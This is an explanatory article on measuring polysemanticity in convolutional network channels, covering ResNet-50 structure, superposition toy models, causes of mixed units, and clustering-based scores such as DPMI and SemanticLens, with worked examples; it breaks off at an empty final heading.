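# Measuring how many concepts a unit in a convolutional network encodes, and describing its concept circuits automatically

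## Channels, concepts and circuits in a convolutional network

A convolutional neural network is a program that analyses images by passing them through a series of layers, each of which compares its input with a set of small patterns. The network learns these patterns by training on labelled pictures, and researchers have long wanted to know what they are. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the modern effort to work by Zeiler and Fergus in 2014, who made the patterns of an early network visible and found edges in its first layers and increasingly complex shapes in later ones. People could explain a network's decisions by naming its internal units, but only if each unit stood for one thing, such as an edge, a wheel or a dog's head. Many units respond to several unrelated things, so a single name for such a unit is wrong at least part of the time.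 One line of research therefore tries to measure how many concepts a unit mixes, and to describe in words the parts and connections that carry each concept.

### One image through a ResNet-50

Researchers often run tests on ResNet-50, one of the networks that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained on ImageNet in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. ImageNet has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The network's input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel.

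The first layer holds 64 filters. A filter is a small block of weights, here 7 by 7 pixels by 3 colours, or 147 numbers. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products. The sum is large where the image resembles the filter's pattern. The filter then moves two pixels (its stride), and the process repeats until the sums fill a grid of 112 by 112 numbers. After a rescaling step, an operation called ReLU turns every negative number into zero. The result is the filter's activation map for this image, and each of the 64 maps is one channel of the layer.

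A channel responds to the same pattern wherever it occurs in the picture, because the same filter produces every number in the channel's map. Papers differ in how they use the terms "neuron" and "activation map". In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) at one point distinguish a "neuron", a single position in the grid, from a "channel", the whole map, but elsewhere they call whole channels neurons, as many other papers do. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) use "activation map" for a gradient with respect to the input, not for a channel's output.

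From the second layer on, each filter spans all the channels of the layer before it, so it can respond to combinations of features, such as a dark disc with a horizontal edge above it. ResNet-50 has 48 such layers, arranged in 16 blocks of three, plus the first layer and the final classifier, for a total of 50. Deeper in the network, the maps get smaller and the number of channels grows.

| Stage | Blocks | Channels at the output | Size of each map | Receptive field, in pixels |
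|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | none | 64 | 112 × 112 | 7 |
| Second stage | 3 | 256 | 56 × 56 | 35 |
| Third stage | 4 | 512 | 28 × 28 | 99 |
| Fourth stage | 6 | 1,024 | 14 × 14 | 291 |
| Fifth stage | 3 | 2,048 | 7 × 7 | 483 |

Each block also has a shortcut, which adds the block's input to its output, channel by channel. Channel 700 at the end of a block is channel 700 from the start of the block plus what the three layers add. Where the number of channels changes, a small extra layer converts the input first. After the last block, the network averages each of the 2,048 maps into one number, and every class score is a weighted sum of these averages. Explaining a score in words requires a word for each channel that contributes much to it, which is one reason so much of the work concentrates on the last block.

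The right-hand column of the table gives the receptive field: the width of the image region that can influence one number in the map. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive it from the filter widths $k_l$ and the strides $s_l$ of the successive layers:

$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

The first layer has a receptive field of 6 + 1 = 7 pixels, and the pooling step after it, 3 wide at a stride of 2, adds 4 more. By the end of the network, the receptive field is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the input, so every value in the last block can in principle depend on the whole image.

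In practice, pixels near the centre of the receptive field affect the output far more than those near the edge, because they reach it along many more paths. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured this influence by the derivative of one output with respect to each input pixel, and found that it falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve. In their analysis of simplified networks with $n$ stacked layers, the theoretical field grows in proportion to $n$, but the effective field grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. Shortcut connections make the effective field even smaller. So although the entire image can affect a channel in the last block, the channel typically responds to only part of it.

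### A channel for cats and cars, and a circuit for cars

The best-known mixed channel is in a later layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier somewhat older than ResNet-50. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found it by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels step by step until a chosen channel responded strongly. They also optimized the pictures to differ from one another. For this channel, the pictures showed cats, foxes and car bodies.

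Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, returned to this channel and reported that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They considered whether it might track some subtle visual element that cats and cars share, but rejected this because the synthetic pictures show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Their glossary defines a polysemantic feature as one that responds to multiple unrelated latent variables, that is, to several independent facts about the image. The opposite is a pure, or monosemantic, feature. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, show another channel of the same architecture that responds to dog noses and metal poles, "and maybe boats". Such reports are typically this tentative because researchers usually find these channels by looking through the examples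 that activate them most strongly and noticing several kinds of thing.

A mixed channel is hard to interpret, and connections between mixed channels are harder still. Olah and colleagues point out that if a channel with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations, which researchers cannot study individually.

*Zoom In* defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network, consisting of a set of features and the weights between them. The weights between two channels in neighbouring convolutional layers form a small grid, with one weight for each relative position. Activity in the earlier channel at a given position excites the later channel if the weight for that position is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

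The car circuit shows how to read such grids. A channel in InceptionV1 responds to cars and takes its input from channels for car parts in earlier layers. Wheels excite it from the lower part of its input window, and car windows excite it from the upper part. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several channels that seem to respond mainly to other things, particularly dogs, rather than forming a better car channel. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and take it as a hint that polysemantic channels serve a purpose, since the network had a clean car channel and then mixed it with something else. This is only one circuit, and people found and read it by hand. The reading is also approximate, because many connections in InceptionV1 run through two convolutions in a row, and the grids in the essay are the product of both, which ignores a ReLU in between.

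Later papers use "circuit" in other senses. Cirillo and colleagues require the subgraph to be causally responsible for a behaviour, which only an intervention can establish. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024), a method for splitting polysemantic channels, bases the edges on how much each lower channel contributed to a response on a particular image. So the same channel can have one circuit based on its weights, another based on the contributions to its response to a photograph of a taxi, and a third based on what happens when parts of the network are switched off.

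### Unrelated, varied or merely unfamiliar

A set of strongly activating pictures that looks mixed need not come from a polysemantic channel. A channel may instead respond to one concept that comes in several appearances. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, worked with a relative of AlexNet, an earlier and simpler convolutional network, and began with its output units, one per class. The unit for "grocery store" responds to rows of produce, to a scene with a cashier and to the façade seen from the car park. The unit for "bell pepper" responds to red, yellow and green ones, alone or in groups. The pictures differ as much as cats and cars do, yet the concept is one, and here there is no doubt about it, because the training labels put the pictures together. Nguyen and colleagues call such units multifaceted. (*Zoom In* uses the word more widely, for any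 feature that responds to several different cases, and counts polysemantic ones among them.)

Channels inside a network have no labels giving the number of concepts they encode, but their connections sometimes provide evidence. Olah and colleagues describe channels in InceptionV1 that respond to dog heads in any pose. Over three layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other, and then joins them in channels that respond to both. A person would say that these channels detect just dog heads, but a method based on incoming connections could find two groups in them because their inputs come from two distinct sources.

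Other channels respond to a single property that people do not recognise at first. High-low frequency detectors, also in InceptionV1, respond where fine texture meets a smooth area, as at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Olah and colleagues say these units initially confused them. *Feature Visualization* gives another example. The first synthetic picture for one channel suggested that it detected the tops of dog heads, but more varied pictures suggested that it responded to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the channel included a seemingly unrelated one of a spoon, whose colour and texture were close enough to those of fur.

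Nguyen and colleagues found a unit in a hidden layer of their network whose top 15 images included turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks. They suggested "something underwater" as its best description and offered two explanations, which could both be true. Their grouping may have been too coarse, and asking for more groups would have separated the animals. Or the unit may really be an amalgam, or represent an abstract concept, because the network uses it for many classes. They also tried two techniques that trace a response back to the pixels, but neither settled the question.

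These examples affect how to interpret any count of the concepts a channel encodes. Suppose a method sorts the pictures that activate a channel most strongly into four groups. For the underwater unit, the right count might be four or one. For the bell pepper unit, the four groups would be colours and viewpoints, and splitting the unit would break up a single concept. The cat-and-car channel has three concepts if cat faces, cat legs and car fronts are counted separately, or two if both parts of the cat count as "cat". Any count depends on a rule for when two pictures show the same concept. That rule may be based on how the pictures look, on incoming connections, on what people can name or on what later layers do with the signal, and the choice of rule changes the count in exactly the cases that are hard to judge. Nguyen and colleagues set their number of facets by hand and called it an open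 question how to identify the true number automatically.

A count of one concept can also be wrong. If one concept activates a channel much more strongly than another, its images can fill the whole list of those that activate the channel most, and the weaker concept never appears.

### Collecting, comparing, grouping and tracing back

Methods in this field mostly recombine the same few operations. The first is collecting top-activating patches. Researchers run the network on every image of a probing dataset, take the highest value in a channel's activation map as the channel's response to that image, and keep the images with the highest responses. Dreyer and colleagues keep 100 images from the ImageNet test set for each channel; Nguyen and colleagues, for hidden units, kept the top 1,000 (2 per cent) of 50,000 validation images. Since a channel usually reacts to part of a picture, researchers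 then crop each image to the region that matters for the response. Without the crop, the images for a car-wheel channel would also show a street, a driver and some sky, which would affect any comparison between them.

The patches have the advantage of being real photographs, but they show only what the probing dataset contains, and they cannot show whether something causes a response or only tends to accompany it. The element they have in common is not always visible either. Cadena (2018) notes in *Diverse feature visualizations* that such patches sometimes give only a hint of what a unit selects.

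Researchers often use CLIP to compare image patches by meaning instead of by pixels. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, which produce vectors of the same length. For each batch of N images and their N texts, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N matching pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ mismatched pairs (*Machine Learning for Brain Disorders*, 2023). After training, a photograph of a cat and the phrase "a photo of a cat" have similar vectors (*Generative Models*, 2026), and two photographs of cats usually do too.

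The distance between two patches is the distance between their embeddings, $d_{ij} = \lVert e_i - e_j \rVert$. For vectors of length one, this carries the same information as the cosine, because $d_{ij}^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta_{ij}$. But CLIP's training determines which patches count as similar. Dreyer and colleagues state that they assume such embeddings to be ideal indicators of what people can interpret. The dog and the spoon may well lie far apart in CLIP's space, although they excite the same channel for the same reason.

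Clustering groups points by the distances between them. In k-means, one first chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It returns k groups whatever the data look like, so with k = 2 it will split even a perfectly monosemantic channel into two groups. The number of groups therefore doesn't show how many concepts the channel encodes, and one also has to consider how far apart the groups are.

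Density-based clustering does not require the number of clusters in advance. The user instead sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours, and a point with at least that many neighbours within the radius counts as dense. The algorithm joins dense points that lie within the radius of each other into one cluster, adds the points at the edges, and treats isolated points as noise. It can find a single cluster or none. The result still depends on the radius, since a larger one merges turtles with sharks and a smaller one separates them.

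Attribution looks at where a response came from. For channel $k$ in one layer and channel $i$ in the layer below, activation times gradient is

$$R_i = A_i \,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i},$$

the strength of the lower channel multiplied by the sensitivity of the upper channel to it. Where the lower channel has a whole map, one adds the products over its positions. Dreyer and colleagues use this formula as a simple version of layer-wise relevance propagation, a procedure that passes a response backwards through the network and divides it among the lower channels according to their share in producing it.

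In an invented example where each signal is a single number, a channel receives signals from a wheel channel with weight 2, a whisker channel with weight 3 and a sky channel with weight −1, then applies a ReLU. On a picture of a car, the signals are 3, 0 and 1, so the response is 6 + 0 − 1 = 5. On a picture of a cat, they are 0, 2 and 1, so the response is 0 + 6 − 1 = 5. The responses are the same, but the contribution vectors, (6, 0, −1) and (0, 6, −1), are clearly different, and one can cluster such vectors just as one clusters CLIP embeddings.

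A signal's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Without the wheel signal, the car picture would give −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the response would fall by 5, although the wheel's contribution was 6. Over several layers with many ReLUs, the difference can be much larger.

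## Theory and small models where the number of concepts is known

Nobody knows for certain whether the cat-and-car channel encodes two concepts or three, so it cannot be used to check methods that count concepts. Researchers instead train very small networks on synthetic data in which they choose the number of concepts. They also use these networks to study why training produces mixed channels. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

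### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a network to compress a list of numbers and then restore it. Each number $x_i$ stands for one feature of an imaginary input, such as a floppy ear in a picture. It is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise lies somewhere between 0 and 1. The network turns $n$ features into $m$ hidden values, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and estimates the features from those:

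$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction along which the hidden layer stores feature $i$, and $b$ is a list of constants. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the squared error between $x$ and $x'$, with each feature's error weighted by an importance $I_i$ that the researchers chose.

In the smallest case, there are two features and one hidden value. The network can store one feature and drop the other, with $W = [1, 0]$. Or it can store both with $W = [1, -1]$, so that a positive hidden value means the first feature is present and a negative value means the second is. This code fails only when both are present, because they cancel. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the average squared error for features that are either 0 or 1 and occur independently with probability $p$. Dropping a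 feature gives an error of $p$. Sharing the hidden value gives $2p^2$, since both estimates are wrong whenever the features occur together. For $p = 0.1$, the errors are 0.1 and 0.02. Sharing needs the final ReLU, because a purely linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two hidden values, and found that the arrangement depended on how sparse the features were. On dense data, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four features, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it stored all five, as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had hidden values.

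For this linear version, the error is roughly

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2.$$

The first sum shrinks as the network stores more features at full length. The second grows as their directions overlap, because each feature then disturbs the estimates of the others, an effect known as interference. In a linear network, storing an extra feature never reduces the first sum by more than the interference adds to the second. With a ReLU it can, because the ReLU removes some of the interference. If only one feature is present and another points partly the opposite way, the estimate for the absent feature is negative, and the ReLU correctly sets it to zero. In sparser data, fewer inputs contain several features at once, so this correction fails less often. Shi and colleagues give an example with three directions at 120 degrees to each other.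 The network recovers any single feature exactly, but if all three are equally strong, their directions add up to zero and the network can't distinguish the input from an empty one.

Wider layers have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Images also seem to meet the sparsity condition. Elhage and colleagues point out that most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, no curve and no dog head. If a layer stores more features than it has channels, some channels must respond to several features. This would explain why InceptionV1 spreads its car signal over channels that detect dogs.

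Even so, Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". One difference is that hidden values in their basic model can be negative, but a channel's output after a ReLU cannot, so the channel cannot use the code $[1, -1]$. Cats and cars both raise the activation of the cat-and-car channel, and later layers need other channels to tell them apart.

### How much of a dimension each feature receives

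Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure sharing with a quantity they call capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature occupies:

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all features, including $i$ itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and one that the network does not store has a capacity of 0. The capacities of all features together cannot exceed the number of dimensions. For two equal features in one dimension, with $W = [1, -1]$,

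$$C_1 = \frac{(1 \cdot 1)^2}{(1 \cdot 1)^2 + (1 \cdot (-1))^2} = \frac{1}{2},$$

and likewise for the second. In the pentagon, each feature has two fifths of a dimension.

Scherlis and colleagues treat training as dividing a limited amount of capacity among features. The error is lowest when moving capacity from one feature to another would not reduce it further. The most important features each get their own dimension, because even the last bit of capacity reduces the error more there than it would for any other feature. The least important features get no capacity, and those in between share dimensions, with capacity divided so that a little more would reduce the error equally for each of them.

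The boundaries come from a model that has to reproduce a weighted sum of squares, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The outcome depends on the kurtosis $k$, the average fourth power of a feature after scaling it to mean 0 and variance 1. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and high for a quantity that is usually zero and occasionally large. Let $\lambda$ be the importance above which a feature gets a dimension to itself. For $k$ above 3, features with $v_i$ below $2\lambda/(k-1)$ get no dimension, and those between that limit and $\lambda$ share dimensions. For $k$ of 3 or less, each feature gets a full dimension or none.

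The case of two equal features shows where the threshold of 3 comes from. With both importances set to 1, the average error in this model is $k-1$ if one feature takes the whole dimension and $4(k-1)/(k+1)$ if the two share it equally. Sharing gives the smaller error exactly when the kurtosis $k$ is greater than 3. For a feature that is present with probability $p$ and then uniformly distributed around zero, the kurtosis is $9/(5p)$, which exceeds 3 when the feature is present in fewer than 60 per cent of inputs. At 10 per cent, the kurtosis is 18, and sharing reduces the error from 17 to about 3.6.

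Superposition depends on how a network is built and trained, as well as on sparsity and importance, which are properties of the data and the task. In the model of Elhage and colleagues, features often form small groups, such as pairs or pentagons, that interfere only among themselves, so one can choose axes that each mix only a few features. In the quadratic model, all the features that share dimensions form one large group, so every neuron mixes many features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, changes the degree of superposition in small models, so the number of features stored in its experiments depends partly on training settings.

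Capacity can't be used directly to count the concepts in a channel of ResNet-50. Computing it requires the directions $W_i$, which are unknown in a trained network. Capacity is also defined for features rather than channels. Rotating all the directions together changes what every channel responds to but leaves every capacity the same.

### Mixed channels without superposition

Suppose a layer has two channels and stores two features, "cat" along the direction (1, 0) and "car" along (0, 1). Each channel responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees turns "cat" into (0.71, 0.71) and "car" into (−0.71, 0.71), so the first channel goes up for cats and down for cars, and the second goes up for both. Both channels are now polysemantic, but the directions are still at right angles, each feature has a capacity of 1, and rotating back separates the features perfectly. Shi and colleagues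 use this rotation to argue that polysemanticity, unlike the overlap between features, depends on the choice of coordinates.

The conclusion still holds after a ReLU, although the exact rotation does not apply because channels cannot go below zero. If channel A responds with strength 1 to both cats and cars, and channel B responds with strength 1 to cars only, then B gives the strength of "car" and A minus B gives the strength of "cat". Channel A is polysemantic even though the layer has as many channels as features and loses no information.

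There is some reason to expect features to line up with channels in a convolutional network. The ReLU acts on each channel separately, which makes the channels special directions, and Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. In a layer without such an operation, one could rotate the activations and undo the rotation in the next weights without changing what the network computes, so there would be no reason to look at single coordinates. But a privileged basis only encourages this alignment, and features may still lie along other directions.

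Some mixed responses may come from codes in which features aren't directions at all, or from calculations that need to combine two quantities. A layer can multiply $x$ and $y$ by using the identity

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}(x+y)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x-y)^2.$$

A unit that computes the first term responds when either quantity is large. Someone who varied $x$ and $y$ one at a time would call it polysemantic, although the layer handles only two quantities and has enough room for both. Black and colleagues also found evidence of nonlinear codes in InceptionV1, a convolutional network. They scaled the activations of a layer, which leaves their direction unchanged, and found that the meaning of the representation changed in later layers. If features were purely directions, scaling should have changed only their strength.

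Random initial weights are another possible cause of polysemanticity. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) examines networks with at least as many neurons as features, so every feature could have had its own neuron. Before training, each feature happens to correlate slightly more with one neuron than with the others. If training also encourages sparse activations, that neuron tends to become the only one that represents the feature. When the same neuron has the strongest initial correlation with two features, such as dogs and aeroplanes, it can end up representing both.

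An earlier report on this work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, estimates how often this happens. With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, there are about $n^2/2$ pairs of features, and each pair has a $1/m$ chance of starting out on the same neuron. In half of these collisions the two features have opposite signs, so they can share the neuron without interfering with each other, as in the code $[1, -1]$. That gives roughly $n^2/4m$ polysemantic neurons. Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed well with the formula, which predicts 64 polysemantic neurons at the smallest width and 4 at the largest. Avoiding polysemantic neurons by width alone would require on the order of $n^2$ neurons.

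These collisions are unusually harmless in this set-up because each training input contains exactly one feature, so two features that share a neuron are never present together. In a discussion of the report, a reader predicted that mixing would fall sharply if features could occur together. The researchers agreed that the assumption of one feature per input matters, but considered it fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely coincide. They also produced the sparse activations with a penalty that is not common in practice, although the later paper finds that noise in the neurons can have the same effect. The opposite signs again require hidden values that can be negative.

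The cause matters because it affects which remedy could work. If the cause is superposition, adding enough channels could in principle give each feature its own. Accidental mixing may persist in a much wider layer, but a change in training might remove it. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests duplicating a mixed neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to the copies and training further, in the hope that each copy will come to encode one feature. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in trained networks. A list of the images that excite a channel can't identify the cause, since any of these causes could produce the same list.

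### From mixed activations back to separate features

If features overlap, recovering them from the activations would show how many each channel carries. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) combine three bodies of work to argue that this recovery is possible. An earlier version, *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), gives the details.

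The argument starts from a theorem about networks trained to classify. If images arise from a set of hidden variables in a particular way, and training reaches the lowest possible error, then the network's activations are a linear function of those variables. This holds even though the image is a nonlinear function of the variables and the network is a nonlinear function of the image. To illustrate this, Klindt and colleagues used a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network. They added its activations for a picture of an elephant to its activations for a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the activations for a picture of both, and a wider set of examples gave the same result.

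The next step is to undo the linear mixing. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics concerned with reconstructing signals from few measurements, gives conditions under which $M$ activations suffice to recover $N$ features when at most $K$ are present at once. Up to a constant factor, one needs

$$M > K \log\frac{N}{K}.$$

If its constant were 1, the formula would allow about 360 of an assumed 100,000 features to be present at once in the 2,048 channels at the end of ResNet-50. The formula assumes that the directions of the features are known, but in practice one also has to learn them from the activations, by searching for a set of directions that reproduces each activation vector from only a few of them. This search can end in many different solutions. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that do this quickly, fall short of the best possible recovery.

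Because the true features are unknown, the last step is to test whether people can make sense of the recovered ones. Klindt and colleagues assume that a true feature is easier to interpret than a mixture. This is plausible for elephants and pink balls, but less so for the high-low frequency detectors that puzzled researchers at first. In earlier work on convolutional networks by members of the group, combinations of units were on average easier to interpret than single units, which gives the general idea some support. One would expect this result if features lay along directions other than the channels, with or without superposition.

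The steps rest on partly conflicting assumptions. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes as many dimensions as hidden variables, while superposition means having fewer dimensions than variables. The theorem also often assumes dense variables on a sphere, while the recovery step requires sparse ones. Some properties, such as the pose of an object, may not fit a straight direction. So the framework gives reasons to look for separate features behind mixed channels, but it doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right features or the right number of them.

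### The Dirichlet Process Polysemanticity Index

Another approach sets features aside and scores each neuron directly. *DPMI* (Gupta and Kumar, ICML 2026) proposes the Dirichlet Process Polysemanticity Index, which combines an estimate of the number of components in a neuron's data with a measure of how distinct those components are.

The estimate comes from a mixture model. A Gaussian mixture describes a cloud of points as the sum of several bell-shaped clusters. In the ordinary version, as in k-means, the user has to choose the number of clusters. A Dirichlet process removes this requirement by assigning probabilities to groupings with any number of clusters. One can picture the points arriving one by one. After $i$ points, the next one joins a cluster that already has $n_c$ members with probability $n_c/(i+\alpha)$, or starts a new cluster with probability $\alpha/(i+\alpha)$. The model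 combines these probabilities with how well the resulting bell shapes fit the data, so a new cluster appears only if it improves the fit enough.

The user still has some influence on the number of clusters through $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$ and 100 points, the expected number before any data are observed is about five. The bell shape also affects the count, because the model may need two or three bells to cover a curved cloud produced by a single concept.

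A count alone would treat two clusters that almost coincide like two that lie far apart. Gupta and Kumar therefore weight it by the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of components. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$, this is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly one distribution stands in for another. The result is 0 if $P$ and $Q$ are the same and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 if they do not overlap at all. With a plain product of count and divergence, for example, two components would score 1.8 at a divergence of 0.9 but only 0.2 at a divergence of 0.1. The weighting should thus limit the damage when the model splits one concept into overlapping bells.

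On toy units with known answers, the index reached a rank correlation of 0.755 with the truth, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen polysemantic unit scores higher than a randomly chosen monosemantic one, was 0.877, where guessing would give 0.5. The index did better than seven other scores. Removing the Dirichlet process lowered the correlation by only 0.040 to 0.045, so most of the performance seems to come from other parts of the method, although Gupta and Kumar call the process essential.

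Gupta and Kumar also tested the index on a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock. Networks can solve such tasks with waves of different frequencies, so a Fourier analysis, which breaks a signal down into its frequencies, provides an independent check on the index. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.255. The probability of getting such a correlation by chance is below one in a hundred million, but this only rules out a correlation of zero. The square of 0.255 is about 0.07, so the two orderings have little in common. Part of the drop may be due to the test itself, since a neuron that combines two waves need not produce two separate clusters.

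Success on toy units is therefore weak evidence about a trained image network. It shows that the index can detect the kind of mixing built into those units. Nobody has a list of the features in ResNet-50. Elhage and colleagues tentatively define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, and admit that this is slightly circular. Real concepts also vary in ways that the independent features of the basic toy models do not. A unit for bell peppers could get a high score because red and green ones form separate clusters. A better test would use image networks in which researchers had planted a known number of varied concepts. Gupta and Kumar's earlier score, from *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025), applies directly to channels of ResNet-50, but the true number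 of concepts in those channels is also unknown.

The same uncertainty affects the broadest result in *DPMI*. Across six architectures, neurons in language models scored 0.803 standard deviations higher than those in vision models. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a random language neuron would outscore a random vision neuron about 71 per cent of the time, so the two groups overlap considerably. The direction of the difference fits the impression of Elhage and colleagues that clean neurons are rare in large language models. But six architectures are little evidence for what Gupta and Kumar call a "robust cross-modal law", however many neurons each contains. Language also has a complication that images lack. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron may respond in several contexts because they contain the same word in different senses, such as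 "bank" for a river and for money. A score that counts these senses as separate concepts would make language models look more polysemantic than they are.

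## Scores computed from the images that excite a channel

Researchers can find the images that excite a channel most without knowing the channel's true features. The channel probably encodes one concept if those images all resemble one another, and several if they fall into separate groups. Several scores use this idea. They differ mainly in how they measure resemblance and treat the groups, and these choices affect which channels count as polysemantic.

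### Clarity and polysemanticity in SemanticLens

Two of the simplest scores come from Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. SemanticLens is a toolkit for searching a network for concepts and auditing its decisions. It collects the images that excite each channel most, crops away the regions that contributed less than 1 per cent as much as the most important one, and represents the channel by a second network's embeddings of the crops. For these scores, the second network is by default DINOv2, which learned from images without labels or captions.

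Clarity is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of the $n$ embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_n$:

$$I_{\text{clarity}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

For the polysemanticity score, a standard clustering algorithm divides the embeddings into two clusters, $V^{(1)}$ and $V^{(2)}$. The score adds up the vectors in each cluster and compares the directions of the two sums:

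$$I_{\text{poly}} = 1 - \cos\Big(\sum_{v \in V^{(1)}} v,\; \sum_{v \in V^{(2)}} v\Big)$$

The definition allows more than two clusters, but Dreyer and colleagues used two throughout. Three invented cases, each with four vectors of length one in a plane, show how the scores behave.

| Directions of the four embeddings | Clarity | Directions of the two clusters | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
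| 0°, 0°, 0°, 0° | 1 | 0° and 0° | 0 |
| 0°, 0°, 90°, 90° | 0.33 | 0° and 90° | 1 |
| 0°, 30°, 60°, 90° | 0.60 | 15° and 75° | 0.5 |

With two vectors at 0° and two at 90°, two of the six pairs have a similarity of 1 and the other four have 0, so clarity is 2/6. The evenly spread vectors form three pairs 30° apart, two pairs 60° apart and one pair 90° apart. Their similarities add up to about 3.60, and dividing by six gives a clarity of 0.60. The cluster directions are 60° apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.5.

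The evenly spread vectors do not form groups. They could come from a channel for dog heads whose images vary continuously from heads facing left to heads facing right. A person would call that one concept, but the algorithm has to return two clusters, so it splits the range in the middle and the channel scores 0.5, or half polysemantic. Two tight groups at 15° and 75° would get the same score. Clarity doesn't distinguish groups from a continuum either. Four vectors spaced evenly at steps of 41° have a clarity of 0.33, the same as two tight pairs at right angles.

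The polysemanticity score also ignores the sizes of the clusters, because the cosine depends only on direction. Suppose 29 of a channel's 30 images have the same embedding and the last image's embedding is at a right angle to it. The best split puts that last image in its own cluster, which gives a polysemanticity score of 1, although clarity is 0.93. A channel that responds equally to three unrelated concepts, with embeddings at right angles to each other, also scores 1. The score therefore measures how far apart two clusters are and can't be used to count a channel's concepts.

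Dreyer and colleagues also considered using the increase in clarity from the whole set to the clusters as the score. This would give 0, 0.67 and 0.27 in the three cases above, a somewhat lower score for the continuum. But it agreed less well with people's judgements, and they kept the comparison of cluster directions. In *SPICE*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) criticise methods that fix the number of clusters in advance, and determine the number automatically for each neuron. This removes the forced split, but an automatic method still needs a rule for how different images must be to belong in separate clusters.

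Dreyer and colleagues computed the SemanticLens scores for the last layer before the classifier in several networks trained on ImageNet. ResNet-18, a narrow network, had more polysemantic channels than wider ResNets, as expected if features have to share channels when there are too few. A ResNet-50 trained for longer had clearer channels than the original. The ResNets also had clearer units than vision transformers, which the researchers attribute to the ReLU. These networks differ in more than one respect, so such comparisons can't isolate a cause.

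Dreyer and colleagues also trained their own networks on a small part of ImageNet, varying one setting at a time. Penalizing large activations in the last layer made channels clearer, less redundant and less polysemantic in almost all cases. This agrees with the general idea that sparse activations help, but not with a simple version of accidental mixing, in which sparsity drives unrelated features onto the same neuron. Longer training on the small dataset reduced clarity, the opposite of what the comparison of the two ResNet-50s suggested. When the networks had to name particular animals and objects instead of telling animals from objects, both clarity and polysemanticity tended to rise. Both scores can rise together because a channel's images can be clearer on average even when its two clusters are farther apart, as the example with the one odd image shows.

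### Weighting every image by its activation

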